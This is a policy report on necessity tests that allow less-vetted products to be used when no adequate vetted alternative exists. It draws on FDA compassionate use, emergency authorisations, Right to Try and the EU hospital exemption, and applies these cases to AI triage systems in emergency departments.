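# Necessity tests for deploying less-vetted AI systems

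## What is a necessity test, and when is an AI system "less vetted"?

Most countries forbid the sale of medicines, medical devices and some other risky products until an independent body has assessed them. But a regulator may allow a product whose assessment is unfinished or has never begun when, for example, a patient has a fatal disease that no approved drug treats, or hospitals run out of approved masks in an epidemic. A common condition for such permission is a necessity test, which allows a less-vetted product only where no adequate vetted alternative is available.

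The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, uses two versions of a necessity test. Under "expanded access", also called compassionate use, a seriously ill patient can receive a product still under investigation when, according to FDA's *Expanded Access*, "no comparable or satisfactory alternative therapy options are available". In a public emergency, the agency can also issue an emergency use authorisation, which temporarily permits the use of an unapproved product, but only if it finds that no "adequate, approved, and available alternative" exists.

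The same choice arises with artificial intelligence (AI). A hospital may want to use a new AI system before it has had the independent assessment normally required for that work. One possible rule would allow this only if no assessed system can do the work. To judge such a rule, we need to know what it would require and how it differs from the other tests regulators apply.

### The four parts of the test

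FDA's phrase for emergencies packs several questions together, and a product can do well on some of them and badly on others.

The first step is to define what the product is for and who it is for. The wording of this need greatly affects whether approved products seem to meet it. An emergency department that needs "help with sorting patients" will easily find approved products, but one that needs a tool to rank feverish toddlers from a nurse's free-text notes may find none.

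Someone then has to decide which vetted products are similar enough to the new one, or "equivalent", to be used as comparators. If the standard for equivalence is strict, only products of similar design for the same patients count, so there are few comparators and the test is easy to pass. A loose standard allows almost any product with the same general purpose, so few new products pass. For AI, someone must also decide whether a comparator has to be an AI system or can be an older paper scoring tool.

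A comparator is available if the user can obtain it in practice. FDA may treat an approved product as unavailable if supplies are too small to fully meet the emergency need. Software seldom runs out, but a hospital may be unable to afford a licence, or local rules may bar the product.

The remaining question is whether the comparator is adequate, meaning that it would meet the need well enough. Most of FDA's examples concern particular patients, such as children for whom data raise concerns about the approved product, or people who cannot swallow pills when the approved product is a tablet. An approved product can therefore be adequate for most people but inadequate for some, so the test can have different results for different groups. To be adequate, the comparator does not have to work as well as the new product. If it did, any new product that improved on the comparator would pass, and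 the test would become a search for the best product available.

A dispute over a children's vaccine shows how these questions overlap. Until August 2025, American children aged 6 months to 11 years could receive the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine under an emergency authorisation. FDA (2025) then revoked it, noting that the agency had since approved a rival, Spikevax, for some children of that age, and stating that safety was not the reason. Pfizer had objected that a second manufacturer protects supply. In an internal memorandum, FDA staff replied that Pfizer had offered no evidence that the approved manufacturer would fall short. Pfizer had also argued that parents should be able to choose its lower dose, and the staff replied that it had no comparative data to show that the lower dose was better, or even no worse. On both points, the maker of the less-vetted product bore the burden of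 proof. Yet Spikevax was approved only for children with an underlying condition that put them at high risk, so it was hardly a comparator for a healthy toddler, at least on a strict reading of the label. Much of the argument was about supply and adequacy, but the case is not a pure application of the necessity test, because FDA formally relied on a broader power to protect public health and also cited the falling danger of the disease.

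### How it differs from benefit-risk and proportionality tests

A product can pass a necessity test and still be a bad product. In a benefit-risk test, the regulator judges whether the product's benefits outweigh its harms. The FDA applies this test as a separate criterion for emergency authorisation. The US rules on expanded access also separate the two tests, according to a guide by the University of Utah IRB, a research ethics board.

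Respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter air, have at different times passed the necessity test but not the test of being good enough, and the reverse. In the spring of 2020 American hospitals could not get enough respirators approved by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), so FDA authorised unapproved imports. FDA's *Revoked EUAs for Non-NIOSH-Approved Disposable Filtering Facepiece Respirators* recounts that NIOSH data then indicated that some of the Chinese-made models fell below the expected standard. On 7 May 2020 FDA tightened its criteria and removed dozens of models from its authorised list. Hospitals still lacked approved masks, so the need was as great as before, but FDA no longer trusted these models to be good enough.

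A year later, FDA withdrew permission for all the remaining imports because approved masks had become plentiful and hospitals no longer needed the unapproved ones. At an FDA webinar in July 2021, Maryann D'Alessandro of NIOSH said that some of the unapproved masks had "performed very well" in testing.

The legal record does not separate the benefit-risk test from the necessity test so neatly. In a June 2021 letter to manufacturers and hospitals, the FDA wrote that the benefits of the Chinese-made masks no longer outweighed their risks, but most of the grounds it gave concerned supply and new workplace rules. That makes sense if benefit is measured against the available alternatives. In a shortage, the alternative to an imported mask may be a used mask or none; once supply recovers, the alternative is an approved mask. But a benefit-risk test that makes this comparison includes much of the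 necessity test. It is clearer to use "benefit-risk" only for whether the product is good enough in itself, and to leave the comparison with approved products to the necessity test.

Proportionality concerns whether a measure's aim justifies its intrusion on someone's rights, for instance when a public body collects personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, puts a necessity step before it. In the EDPS's *Necessity & Proportionality*, an authority must justify on objective evidence that it needs to limit the right before it weighs the advantages of doing so against the disadvantages. The EDPS's quick guide advises officials to choose the option that is effective and least intrusive at the necessity step. This step resembles the necessity test for products, but its aim is to keep intrusion low, whereas the product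 test is meant to keep unvetted products out. Suppose a hospital's AI system for ranking patients worked only with access to everyone's full psychiatric history. Even if it did more good than harm and no approved product existed, one could still think that a slightly better queue didn't justify the loss of privacy.

### Vetting as a matter of degree

A vetted AI system has passed the independent assessment its use normally requires. A less-vetted system has skipped that assessment, not finished it, or passed only part of it.

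Certification is the strongest form of vetting. An independent body checks the system against fixed requirements for a stated use and approves it. Independent evaluation is weaker because outside researchers or a public laboratory test the system and report what they find, but nobody takes responsibility for approving it. Many systems have been tested only by their developers, and some have not been tested at all. Many products fall between these levels. The Chinese-made respirators had no US approval, but NIOSH sampled and tested shipments as they arrived. An EU hospital may use a device it made itself without CE marking, which shows that a product has met the EU requirements for sale, but the hospital must publicly declare how far the device meets the safety requirements.

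An approved product can also be less vetted for a particular use. FDA treats an unapproved use of an approved product as needing an emergency authorisation, just as an unapproved product does. Software certified for adults, for example, is less vetted when used on a six-year-old.

Even independent testing is of limited help unless we know what the testers tried. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well six large language models assigned emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency. They scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, with large errors counting more than small ones. Given completed patient records, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. The researchers then gave them the conversation between nurse and patient piece by piece, as it would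 unfold in practice. Every model did worse at every stage than with the completed records, and adding more of the conversation brought no significant improvement. The models fixed on the patient's opening complaint and failed to use important later facts, even though they could identify them.

In a further trial on 50 conversations, models and clinicians could choose when to commit to an answer. Three expert clinicians all scored above 0.88, and the best model scored 0.295. Language models generated these conversations because privacy rules make real ones unavailable. The models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, already have successors, which may well score differently. But a hospital that had seen only the scores on completed records would have had a poor idea of how the same models handled a live conversation, which is where it would want to use them.

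Vetting is separate from safety because it concerns what somebody has checked about a system, rather than what the system does to people. D'Alessandro did not use the leftover masks because "we do not know the long-term stability" of them, but they may have been perfectly sound. A less-vetted system may also do better than current practice. *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models* (Lansiaux, 2025) compared three AI models with nurses on past emergency cases, and the language model had a composite score of 2.5 against −4.3 for the nurses. This retrospective proof of concept is thin evidence about live use, but it is enough to take the possibility seriously. A certified product can also be dangerous for patients of a kind that its assessors never considered.

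### An emergency department and two triage systems

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when an emergency department has more than it can see at once. According to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, a patient ranked too low may wait for hours with a life-threatening illness, while one ranked too high draws staff away from sicker people and adds to the crowding.

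Imagine a department that wants to use a new general-purpose language model for triage. Nurses would enter their notes, and the model would rank the waiting patients. The developer has run its own tests, and outside researchers have studied similar models, but nobody has certified this one for triage. A certified triage product is on the market, but it covers only adults, and the department treats patients of all ages.

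The new model probably fails a necessity test for adults, because the department needs a ranking and the hospital can buy a certified product that supplies one. This holds even if the new model is somewhat better, unless the certified product turns out to perform badly. The answer is different for children, because the certified product is not meant for them. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), which representatives of the EU member states drew up for hospital-made devices, includes a very similar example of an unmet need. In that example, the devices on the market are for adults, but the patients are children, and the values to be measured differ significantly between the two.

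The new model therefore passes the necessity test only for children, which is awkward given the evidence on pediatric triage. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, pairs of notes from 228,104 children's emergency visits and had it pick the more urgent case in each pair. It was right 73% of the time, less often than earlier research had reported for adults using a similar method. It tended to pick younger children. When an infant was sicker than an adolescent, it was right in 89% of pairs, but when the adolescent was sicker, it was right in 52%, which is close to chance. The model did at least as well as clinicians' urgency scores at predicting which child would die within 30 days or stay longer in intensive care. Narang and colleagues still called for separate evaluation in children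 before any clinical use.

General-purpose models also perform unevenly on mixed groups of patients. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, seven of them ranked 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital, and the best agreed with the physicians at only about 0.47, on the same kind of scale that Srirag and colleagues used. These results bear on whether the department's model is good enough to use on children, which is a matter for a benefit-risk test, but not on whether it passes the necessity test for them.

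### The case for the gate and the case against it

People who favour a necessity test want exceptions to stay rare. If the department may use the uncertified model whenever it prefers it, the maker of the certified product gains little from the time and money it spent on assessment, and other developers will notice. With the test in place, a developer that wants to sell to departments treating adults has a reason to seek certification. American regulators have linked necessity to the pursuit of approval for decades. When FDA widened treatment use of experimental drugs in 1987, it required both that no satisfactory alternative exist and that the drug's sponsor be actively pursuing approval. A lack of need can also count against leniency in ordinary approvals. In 2022 FDA argued that the trial of sintilimab, a cancer drug developed in China, met no unmet need, so there was no ground for flexibility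 about data from a single foreign country. Its advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug, as The Cancer Letter reported in *In a 14:1 vote, ODAC nixes a PD-1 drug developed in China*.

Opponents object that a necessity test delays access and protects incumbents. While a hospital department gathers proof that no certified product will do, its patients go without a tool that might help them. And if newcomers have to show that approved products fall short, whoever won approval first has an advantage unrelated to quality. At the July 2021 webinar, Charles Shen, speaking for a mask manufacturer in China, said the firm had applied for NIOSH approval about nine months earlier and was making no progress. D'Alessandro replied that NIOSH was still processing domestic applications first and could not give a date. With the emergency route closed, such a manufacturer could not sell its masks to American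 hospitals as respirators until NIOSH approved them. The vaccine case raised a similar worry about competition. FDA staff accepted that once Pfizer's authorisation ended, only one company would have an approved vaccine for children between 6 months and 4 years.

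## How do compassionate-use programmes check that no other treatment will do?

Compassionate use is a useful example of a necessity test in practice because American doctors have filed thousands of requests under one, and FDA has published yearly counts going back to 2009. In the United States, the test usually concerns one patient at a time. The patient's doctor decides whether any other treatment would do, and FDA then makes its own judgment. The European Union and France apply the test to groups of patients. Since 2018, some dying Americans have also had a route in which only the doctor judges whether another treatment would do.

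### One request, from doctor to regulator

Suppose a woman's cancer has come back after two approved drugs, and a company is testing a third drug in clinical trials. Before she can get it outside a trial, FDA must determine three things under section 312.305(a) of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. She must have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease, with no comparable or satisfactory alternative therapy to diagnose, monitor or treat it. The potential benefit must justify the potential risks, and the risks must not be unreasonable for someone with her disease. Giving her the drug must not interfere with the trials that could lead to its approval. For a single-patient request, her doctor must also judge that the drug is probably no more dangerous to her than the cancer, and FDA must find that she can't get the drug by joining a trial or an existing access programme.

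Under FDA's instructions to physicians, the oncologist is the first to assess the alternatives. The oncologist has to look for a trial the patient could join, confirm that her disease is serious enough, and determine that no other treatment is comparable or satisfactory before asking the company for the drug. The company may decline, and FDA "cannot compel" it to supply the drug, according to the agency's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use Questions and Answers* (2026). A company that agrees will usually write a letter allowing FDA to consult the confidential file the agency already holds on the drug, so the oncologist doesn't have to supply data on manufacturing and toxicity. American law also requires drug companies to publish their policy on such requests, but they can still refuse every request.

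An ethics board, called an institutional review board, must also agree. For a single patient, the doctor can tick a box on the form to ask for a waiver of the full board meeting, and the chair or another designated member can then agree alone. The board's task is to protect the patient's rights and welfare, chiefly by making sure she understands that the drug is unproven. FDA does not ask the board to decide whether another treatment would do.

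The form takes about 45 minutes to complete. In the preamble to the regulations, *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009), FDA said it expects the doctor to give the patient's history and previous treatments, the reason for using this drug at this dose, the plan for monitoring the patient, and the reason no comparable or satisfactory alternative exists. FDA thought this a light burden because a treating doctor already knows most of it. The list does not include a second opinion or a systematic search of the literature.

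If the doctor has filed a new application, FDA has 30 days to refuse the request by placing it on "clinical hold". If it doesn't, the request takes effect, and treatment can start once the ethics board has agreed. In an emergency, the doctor can telephone FDA and treat the patient as soon as an official agrees. The doctor must then send the written request within 15 working days and tell the ethics board about the treatment within five.

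The doctor and FDA both judge the request, but FDA often knows more about the risks, because it holds confidential data from the company's trials. FDA warns that it may therefore reach a different conclusion from the doctor's, and that it usually can't share the information behind it. The doctor is generally better placed to judge the alternatives. A reviewer who knows the field can notice that an oncologist has overlooked an approved drug, but it is much harder for the reviewer, who doesn't see the patient, to dispute the oncologist's claim that the patient could not tolerate a drug.

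The rules for medical devices, a category that includes much medical software, leave more to the doctor's judgment. According to FDA's *Expanded Access Program Report* (2018), a doctor in an emergency may use an unapproved device without asking FDA first if the doctor judges that no generally acceptable alternative exists and that there is no time to get approval. The doctor applies the necessity test alone, and FDA learns of the use afterwards.

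### How FDA reads "comparable or satisfactory"

Because of the word "or", an existing treatment can block a request if it is either comparable to the new drug or merely satisfactory. Read literally, the test rules out an experimental drug whenever an existing treatment works acceptably, even if the experimental drug might work better.

FDA has applied the phrase a little less literally. While FDA was drafting the 2009 rules, a cancer patient objected that some existing treatments are so toxic that they leave people too ill to survive any later treatment. FDA agreed that toxicity bears on whether an alternative is comparable or satisfactory. It said it would consider an experimental drug's lower toxicity together with the approved drug's better-established effectiveness, the patient's ability to tolerate the approved drug, and other clinical factors. Judging each patient separately seems medically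 right, but it makes the test hard for outsiders to check, because two competent reviewers could weigh the same facts and disagree without either making a mistake.

The rules on what the doctor must submit loosen the test further. Under section 312.305(b), the oncologist must either list the treatments that doctors would ordinarily try first or explain why the experimental drug is preferable to the available ones. The second option fits the criterion badly, because a drug can be preferable to an alternative that is perfectly satisfactory. FDA must still make its own finding on alternatives, but it may have to base that finding on a submission that only explains why the drug is preferable.

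The comparison has also shifted from groups to individuals. When FDA first wrote the requirement into its regulations in 1987, for programmes that treated many patients, it asked whether an alternative existed for "that stage of the disease in the intended patient population". The present wording refers only to the disease or condition. The change hardly matters for a single-patient request, since FDA looks at the particular patient anyway. But the older wording was more exact for a programme covering hundreds of people, because it specified whose alternatives the reviewer should look for.

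Whether patients can get a treatment also matters. *Expanded Access Programme*, a paper comparing definitions of the practice, lists situations that can justify a programme for a group of patients, including one where an approved drug has become unavailable because it no longer meets the conditions of its approval. The FDA expects patients to join a clinical trial if they can, but it accepts that a trial may be too far away, and it may refuse a later patient who lives close enough to join one.

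The test has a large gap because a doctor who prescribes an approved drug for an unapproved purpose in ordinary practice generally needs no permission under these rules. FDA's reason is that the drug is already lawfully on the market. Our oncologist could therefore prescribe a drug approved for another cancer without showing any need for it, even if the evidence for using it on this patient were no better than the evidence for the experimental drug. Unlike the rules on emergency authorisation, the compassionate-use test controls which products reach patients but does little to ensure that a product has been vetted for the particular use. If AI rules copied this feature, a hospital could use a triage tool certified for adults on children without having to show any need for it.

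### Nearly every request succeeds

FDA publishes how many requests it receives and how many it allows to proceed. The totals below combine ordinary drugs with biologics, which include vaccines and cell therapies. They are sums of the separate categories in FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* and, for 2018, its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data Archive*. Fiscal years end in September, and 2023 is the latest that FDA has published.

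| Fiscal year | Requests received | Allowed to proceed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,727 | 1,651 | 95.6% |
| 2019 | 1,980 | 1,940 | 98.0% |
| 2020 | 9,434 | 9,379 | 99.4% |
| 2021 | 2,409 | 2,391 | 99.3% |
| 2022 | 2,558 | 2,508 | 98.0% |
| 2023 | 2,398 | 2,362 | 98.5% |

The share was much the same in the first year of the 2009 rules, when FDA received 1,108 requests and allowed 98.2% of them. The jump in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, came almost entirely from emergency requests, most of them for biologics. In 2023 about 98% of requests concerned a single patient. The approval rate for devices was similarly high in 2023, when FDA approved 722 of the 732 single-patient requests that it fully reviewed for devices outside a formal device study.

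We know very little about the refusals. One of the people who commented on the draft rules in 2006 and 2007 asked FDA to track which requests it refused and why. FDA replied that such a system was unnecessary and that it lacked the resources to build one.

One exception came in 2018, when FDA's biologics centre received 123 non-emergency requests for single patients and allowed only 52. According to a footnote in FDA's archive, many of the requests were for the same product, and the agency had found its risks unreasonable for these patients or had too little information to decide. Without those requests the centre's approval rate would have been 91%, which implies that this product accounted for about 66 of the 71 refusals. The footnote does not list the existence of another treatment among the reasons for refusing it.

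The 2026 guidance supports the same conclusion. It gives examples of why FDA might refuse a patient after allowing the same drug for earlier ones: she may have a different tumour type or a second illness, new safety data may have come in, a trial she can join may have opened, or the requests may have begun to delay the drug's development. The examples don't include the approval of a rival treatment in the meantime, which would be an obvious reason, though FDA could still refuse on that ground.

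### A formality, or a filter upstream?

An approval rate of 98% or 99% suggests that the test may be a formality, and a fair amount of other evidence supports this. FDA relies heavily on the doctor's own account of the alternatives, and a new non-emergency application takes effect unless FDA objects. A redesigned form also cut the paperwork from 8 hours to 45 minutes, according to the 2018 assessment, which outside reviewers carried out for FDA. In 2023 FDA allowed all 793 emergency requests for drugs and biologics. Its published figures record no refusal on the ground that an existing treatment would do.

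The rival explanation is that weak requests are dropped before anyone files them. A doctor has to think the drug worth trying and be willing to do the paperwork. The company also has to agree, and FDA acknowledged in 2009 that companies may be reluctant. Doctors can also consult the agency before they apply. Its help desk for cancer doctors, Project Facilitate, recorded 2,791 applications between June 2020 and December 2023, according to The ASCO Post's *Project Facilitate*. A doctor who learns in an early conversation that a request is hopeless may never send it, so it would not appear in the table. The same could happen in emergencies, where doctors telephone before they send the form, though FDA does record some refusals of this kind (18 for biologics in 2022).

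In 2018, unusually, a large batch of weak requests got past the doctors, and FDA stopped most of them. This suggests that FDA does assess the risks of the requests it receives, and that much of its high approval rate probably comes from doctors filtering out weak requests first.

Before a request reaches FDA, only the doctor has to consider whether an approved drug would serve the patient as well. A company deciding whether to supply a drug thinks about its stock, its trials and its legal liability, and has no particular reason to ask about a competitor's approved product. Doctors who treat the gravely ill do have reasons to try approved drugs first. The evidence for those drugs is better, and an insurer may refuse to pay for an experimental drug or for the scans and blood tests that go with it. Because of these pressures, cancer doctors probably apply the test fairly faithfully even if FDA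 rarely enforces it. The pressures would be much weaker in a hospital department choosing between two pieces of software, where the uncertified product might well be cheaper and more convenient.

To find out whether the check works, independent specialists could review a sample of granted requests and judge whether an approved treatment would have been adequate in each case. The approval rate can't show this, because it would be the same whether doctors carefully checked for alternatives or the FDA never asked about them.

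### Groups of patients in Europe, and published reasons in France

Article 83 of Regulation 726/2004, the European Union's provision on compassionate use, lets a member state make an unauthorised medicine available to groups of patients who have a life-threatening, long-lasting or seriously debilitating disease and cannot be treated satisfactorily with an authorised medicine. The medicine must already be in clinical trials or under review for authorisation. The European Medicines Agency's scientific committee can issue an opinion on which patients should receive the medicine and under what conditions. Member states must take this opinion into account, but they decide whether to run a programme.

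The European comparator is narrower than the American one. In the United States any "therapy" can count as the alternative, which on its face includes surgery or radiation. Article 83 mentions only authorised medicines. A patient whom surgeons could treat well, but for whom no authorised drug works, would seem to fail the American test and pass the European one. On the other hand, the European wording makes the reviewer's job easier, because authorised medicines appear on a public register and "therapies" do not. (Europe's hospital exemption for cell and gene therapies is a separate rule with its own history.)

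France has the more demanding system. Since July 2021, companies seeking early access for a medicine have applied to the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the public body that assesses treatments for the French health system. The disease must be serious, rare or disabling, there must be no appropriate treatment, and the patients must be unable to wait. HAS must also have grounds to presume that the medicine is innovative, particularly compared with any clinically relevant comparator. If the medicine has no marketing authorisation yet, the French medicines agency advises on whether it can be strongly presumed safe and effective.

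This differs from the American procedure in two ways. First, the company must make its case for a defined group of patients, so someone must name the existing treatments for that group and say what is wrong with them. Second, HAS publishes its decision with reasons, whereas the FDA generally may not disclose the file containing the equivalent reasoning. A doctor, a competitor or a patients' association can therefore read why HAS found the existing treatments inappropriate and object if it has missed one.

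The French method takes more work for each decision, and a ruling about a group can be wrong for an unusual member of it. France therefore keeps a second route, compassionate access, through which a hospital doctor can ask the medicines agency for a drug for a named patient. This arrangement is sensible because a few thorough public decisions cover the common cases, and a lighter procedure covers the patients they don't fit. It would suit AI systems well, since hundreds of hospitals are likely to want the same model for the same purpose, and there is little point in each of them investigating the alternatives separately.

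### Right to Try leaves the doctor as the only judge

Many American campaigners wanted to take FDA out of the decision. When FDA drafted its 2009 rules, some patient groups argued that people with grave illnesses and no alternatives should have largely unrestricted access to any drug that had passed phase 1, the first small safety trials in humans. FDA declined, but the campaigners then had more success with state legislatures. According to RAPS's *FDA Approved Nearly All Expanded Access Requests*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, more than 30 states had passed "right-to-try" laws by the time Congress was considering a national bill. These laws let terminally ill patients get unapproved drugs from manufacturers without FDA's involvement.

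Congress passed the federal Right to Try Act in May 2018. It applies to patients with a life-threatening disease and to drugs that have completed phase 1 and remain in active development. Neither FDA nor an ethics board has to approve the individual treatment, but the Act keeps a necessity test. The patient must have exhausted approved treatment options and be unable to join a trial of the drug, and a doctor must certify both. The doctor must be in good standing and may not take payment from the manufacturer for the certificate. On paper, "exhausted" is if anything stricter than "satisfactory", because it suggests that the patient must have tried everything. But the Act removed the outside review of the doctor's judgment, so no one is in a position to notice an overly generous certificate before the patient takes the drug.

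Supporters argue first from autonomy. A physician who commented on the 2009 rules said that a seriously ill patient and the patient's doctor, not FDA's reviewers, should decide whether to accept the risks. FDA answered mainly that Congress had instructed it to determine whether there was enough evidence of safety and effectiveness to support the use, and that it could not ignore the instruction. That was a good legal answer in 2009, but it did not address whether the instruction was wise. In 2018 Congress created a route that does not require this determination.

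Supporters can also argue from FDA's own statistics that its review takes time and stops almost nobody, since the agency allows 98% or 99% of requests. Time matters to these patients. *Retrospective evaluation of single patient investigational new drug (IND) requests* followed 56 requests for children with cancer at one hospital over 12 years. FDA approved every one, but eight of the patients never received the drug, six of them because they had become too ill. The figures do not show how much of the delay was FDA's, and much of it may have arisen elsewhere, since the agency can approve an emergency request by telephone.

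Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same statistics. FDAnews' *FDA Approved Over 99 Percent of Expanded Access Requests in 2016* reported that the approval figures had been the agency's main rebuttal to right-to-try bills. If FDA hardly ever refuses a request, removing its review will help very few patients. The need for the manufacturer's consent is a far bigger obstacle, and manufacturers can still refuse a Right to Try request as freely as any other under the Act.

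Requests to FDA rose from 1,727 in fiscal 2018, the year the Act passed, to 2,398 in 2023, which gives this argument some support. If the agency had been a serious barrier, requests might have fallen once patients could go around it. The evidence is indirect, because demand for experimental drugs may have grown for other reasons and the totals leave out anyone who used the new route.

The critics' better argument concerns the few requests that FDA refuses, and I think it is the one supporters find hardest to answer.

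In 2018 the agency was able to withhold one biologic from dozens of patients because it could examine the evidence across many requests at once. A doctor with one patient and a willing manufacturer sees much less of that evidence. According to another comment on the 2009 rules, some 30,000 women with advanced breast cancer had bone marrow transplants before researchers established that the treatment did more harm than good. The transplant was a procedure, not an experimental drug, but the doctors and patients who chose it acted in good faith and had few other options, as they do under Right to Try.

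The two sides also disagree about what happens to the evidence. Some companies feared that a death during compassionate use would count against their drug when they applied for approval. The 2018 Act therefore restricts FDA's use of such outcomes unless they are critical to judging the drug's safety. The fear seems to have had little basis. FDA knows of no case in which side effects reported under expanded access prevented a drug's approval, though in a very small number of cases the reports led to new safety information on an approved drug's label.

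## How has Europe's hospital exemption handled the question of alternatives?

The European Union's hospital exemption lets hospitals use certain gene, cell and tissue therapies that have no EU marketing authorisation. Unlike the compassionate-use programmes, it does not require anyone to show that authorised treatments are missing or inadequate. Many member states have added a necessity test to their national rules, but others have not.

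### Five conditions, none about alternatives

The exemption covers "advanced therapies", which are medicines made from genes, cells or tissues. Swedish doctors, for example, treat severe burns with skin cells grown from the patient's own. Such a therapy normally needs a single EU-wide marketing authorisation, and a specialist committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does most of the assessment.

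Article 28 of Regulation 1394/2007 waives that authorisation on five conditions. The product must be prepared on a non-routine basis and custom-made to fill a prescription for an individual patient. The patient must receive it in the same member state and in a hospital, and a medical practitioner must take exclusive professional responsibility for its use. Exempted products still receive some vetting, because a national regulator must authorise the manufacturing and the state must ensure that quality standards, traceability and safety monitoring are equivalent to those for authorised therapies.

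The conditions limit how often and where a hospital may use such a product, and specify who is responsible for the result. A hospital could, under the EU wording alone, make its own version of a therapy that a company already sells for the same patients. Perhaps the drafters assumed that a product custom-made for one patient would rarely have an authorised alternative. But EU law does not define "non-routine". Eight states take it to mean that the maker prepares each product individually, and even in those states one approval can cover many patients.

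### Twelve states added a test

*Study on the Hospital Exemption* (Rodés Sánchez, Griepink and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the European Commission, compared the national rules. Between September 2023 and April 2025, the researchers searched the literature and regulators' websites, relying on machine translation for many of the national documents. Their main source was interviews with 19 national regulators and 34 manufacturers, supplemented by written answers. They also held a conference and ran a survey that drew 119 responses. These methods are better suited to describing the rules than to measuring what happens under them.

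Researchers found national rules on the exemption in 19 of the 27 member states, 16 of which had approved at least one product. They could not determine how the exemption applies in the other eight states. They counted 110 products approved between 2008 and January 2025 and estimated that 62 were still available. The estimate is uncertain because it includes 24 products in Poland and six in Lithuania whose availability they could not confirm. It also leaves out Italy, which approves the exemption one patient at a time and so has no standing list of available products.

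The table sorts the 19 states by what happens when an authorised advanced therapy already exists for the same disease and patient group. The product counts are sums of the national figures that Rodés Sánchez and colleagues collected.

| Rule when an authorised therapy exists | Member states | Products approved, 2008–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Belgium, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, France, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden | 60 |
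| No exemption, but the rule has exceptions (Denmark), applies in practice (Portugal) or is unofficial (Poland) | Denmark, Poland, Portugal | 30 |
| Case by case | Germany, Spain | 12 |
| No such rule | Austria, Cyprus, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia | 8 |

Slovenia is a borderline case. It describes the exemption as a last resort, but the only restriction it lists concerns patients for whom a clinical trial would be possible.

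The phrase "same disease and same group of patients" sets a fairly strict standard of equivalence. As with the adults-only triage product, a therapy authorised for adults would not stop a hospital from making one for children. But the phrase does not mention adequacy. If a patient has already had the authorised therapy and relapsed, an authorised product still exists for her disease and group, so under a literal reading she could not have the exempted one. The American test handles her case better because the alternative must be "satisfactory" to count.

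The Netherlands has the longest list of restrictions. A Dutch hospital can't use the exemption if an authorised therapy exists, if the patient could join a current trial, if someone could start a trial, or if another exempted product already serves the same patients. The last restriction goes beyond a necessity test, because neither product has been through the EU's assessment. It may help concentrate evidence on one product, but it also favours whichever hospital applied first, even if a later product is better.

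There is little sign that the national tests kept exempted products rare. The nine states with an outright bar approved 60 of the 110 products, while the five with no such rule approved eight. The comparison is weak evidence about cause, because Italy and France would presumably develop more therapies than Malta under any rule. But a bar would plausibly make little difference, because most exempted products have no authorised rival. Of the 19 advanced therapies with EU authorisation in February 2025, 16 were gene therapies and only three were cell therapies or engineered tissues. Those two kinds made up 58 of the 62 exempted products thought to be available.

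The Commission asked whether hospitals keep using the exemption after an authorised therapy for the same disease reaches the market. The researchers answered mainly by listing the national restrictions. They did not report how many applications regulators had refused because an alternative existed, or how many approvals had ended when one became available. FDA's statistics on compassionate use also lack these figures.

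### When no one has agreed a price

Most of the 19 states justify the exemption on the grounds of "unmet medical need". In most countries, according to Rodés Sánchez and colleagues, this means either that no therapy with EU authorisation exists for the disease, or that one exists but patients in that country can't get it because the company and the national authorities have not agreed on price and reimbursement.

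Suppose a company gets EU authorisation for a therapy that repairs damaged knee cartilage, and one country agrees to its price but a neighbouring country does not. A hospital in the first country then loses the right to make its own version, while a hospital in the second keeps it, even though the two products and the patients' injuries are the same in both countries.

This reading of availability is sensible for patients, who gain nothing from a therapy their health system won't buy. It also protects hospitals against a company that wins authorisation and then asks for whatever price it likes. Without the price clause, the health system would have to pay that price or leave patients untreated.

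The health system that negotiates the price often also funds the hospital that makes the exempted product. The hospital can keep making the product until there is a price agreement, which gives the health system less reason to settle. The definition does not depend on whether the company's price was reasonable or which side ended the talks. Belgium partly addresses this problem by also counting a therapy as available if patients can get it through a compassionate-use or medical-need programme. A company without a price agreement there might therefore displace an exempted product by supplying its own through such a programme.

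Any necessity test for AI would have the same problem with licence fees. The European rule at least depends on a national pricing decision, which outsiders can verify. A department's claim that a licence was beyond its budget would be much harder to check.

### Ten patients, or no limit

Some states limit how many patients can be treated under the exemption. The Netherlands allows up to ten during a one-year approval, with some exceptions. Estonia allows up to ten over two years. Belgium sets no fixed figure but refers to the size of a typical phase 1 trial, which is 20 to 30 patients.

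Germany instead counts a product as non-routine if the maker works on a small scale and varies the process for medical reasons to suit the individual patient. A product also counts if the maker has not yet produced enough of it to learn what a full assessment would require. Under this second definition, the exemption should end once the evidence is good enough for ordinary vetting, but someone has to decide when that is.

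A limit on patient numbers is much easier to enforce than a necessity test, because the regulator only has to count. But such a limit doesn't depend on need, and under a ten-patient limit the eleventh patient may be as ill as the first and have as few options. Estonia's regulator has proposed removing the ten-patient limit, partly because it may be too low to make investment worthwhile for manufacturers. For software, it would make more sense to limit time or the number of hospitals than the number of patients, since a triage model can rank thousands of people at little extra cost.

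The length of an approval matters to a necessity test because the alternatives change over time. A Dutch approval lasts one year, so the regulator has a regular occasion to check whether a company has brought an authorised therapy to market. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Ireland, Poland and Slovenia grant approvals with no end date and carry out inspections every one to three years. Belgium, Finland and Ireland also bar products that have authorised alternatives, but a regulator there could check for alternatives at the start and have no fixed date for checking again.

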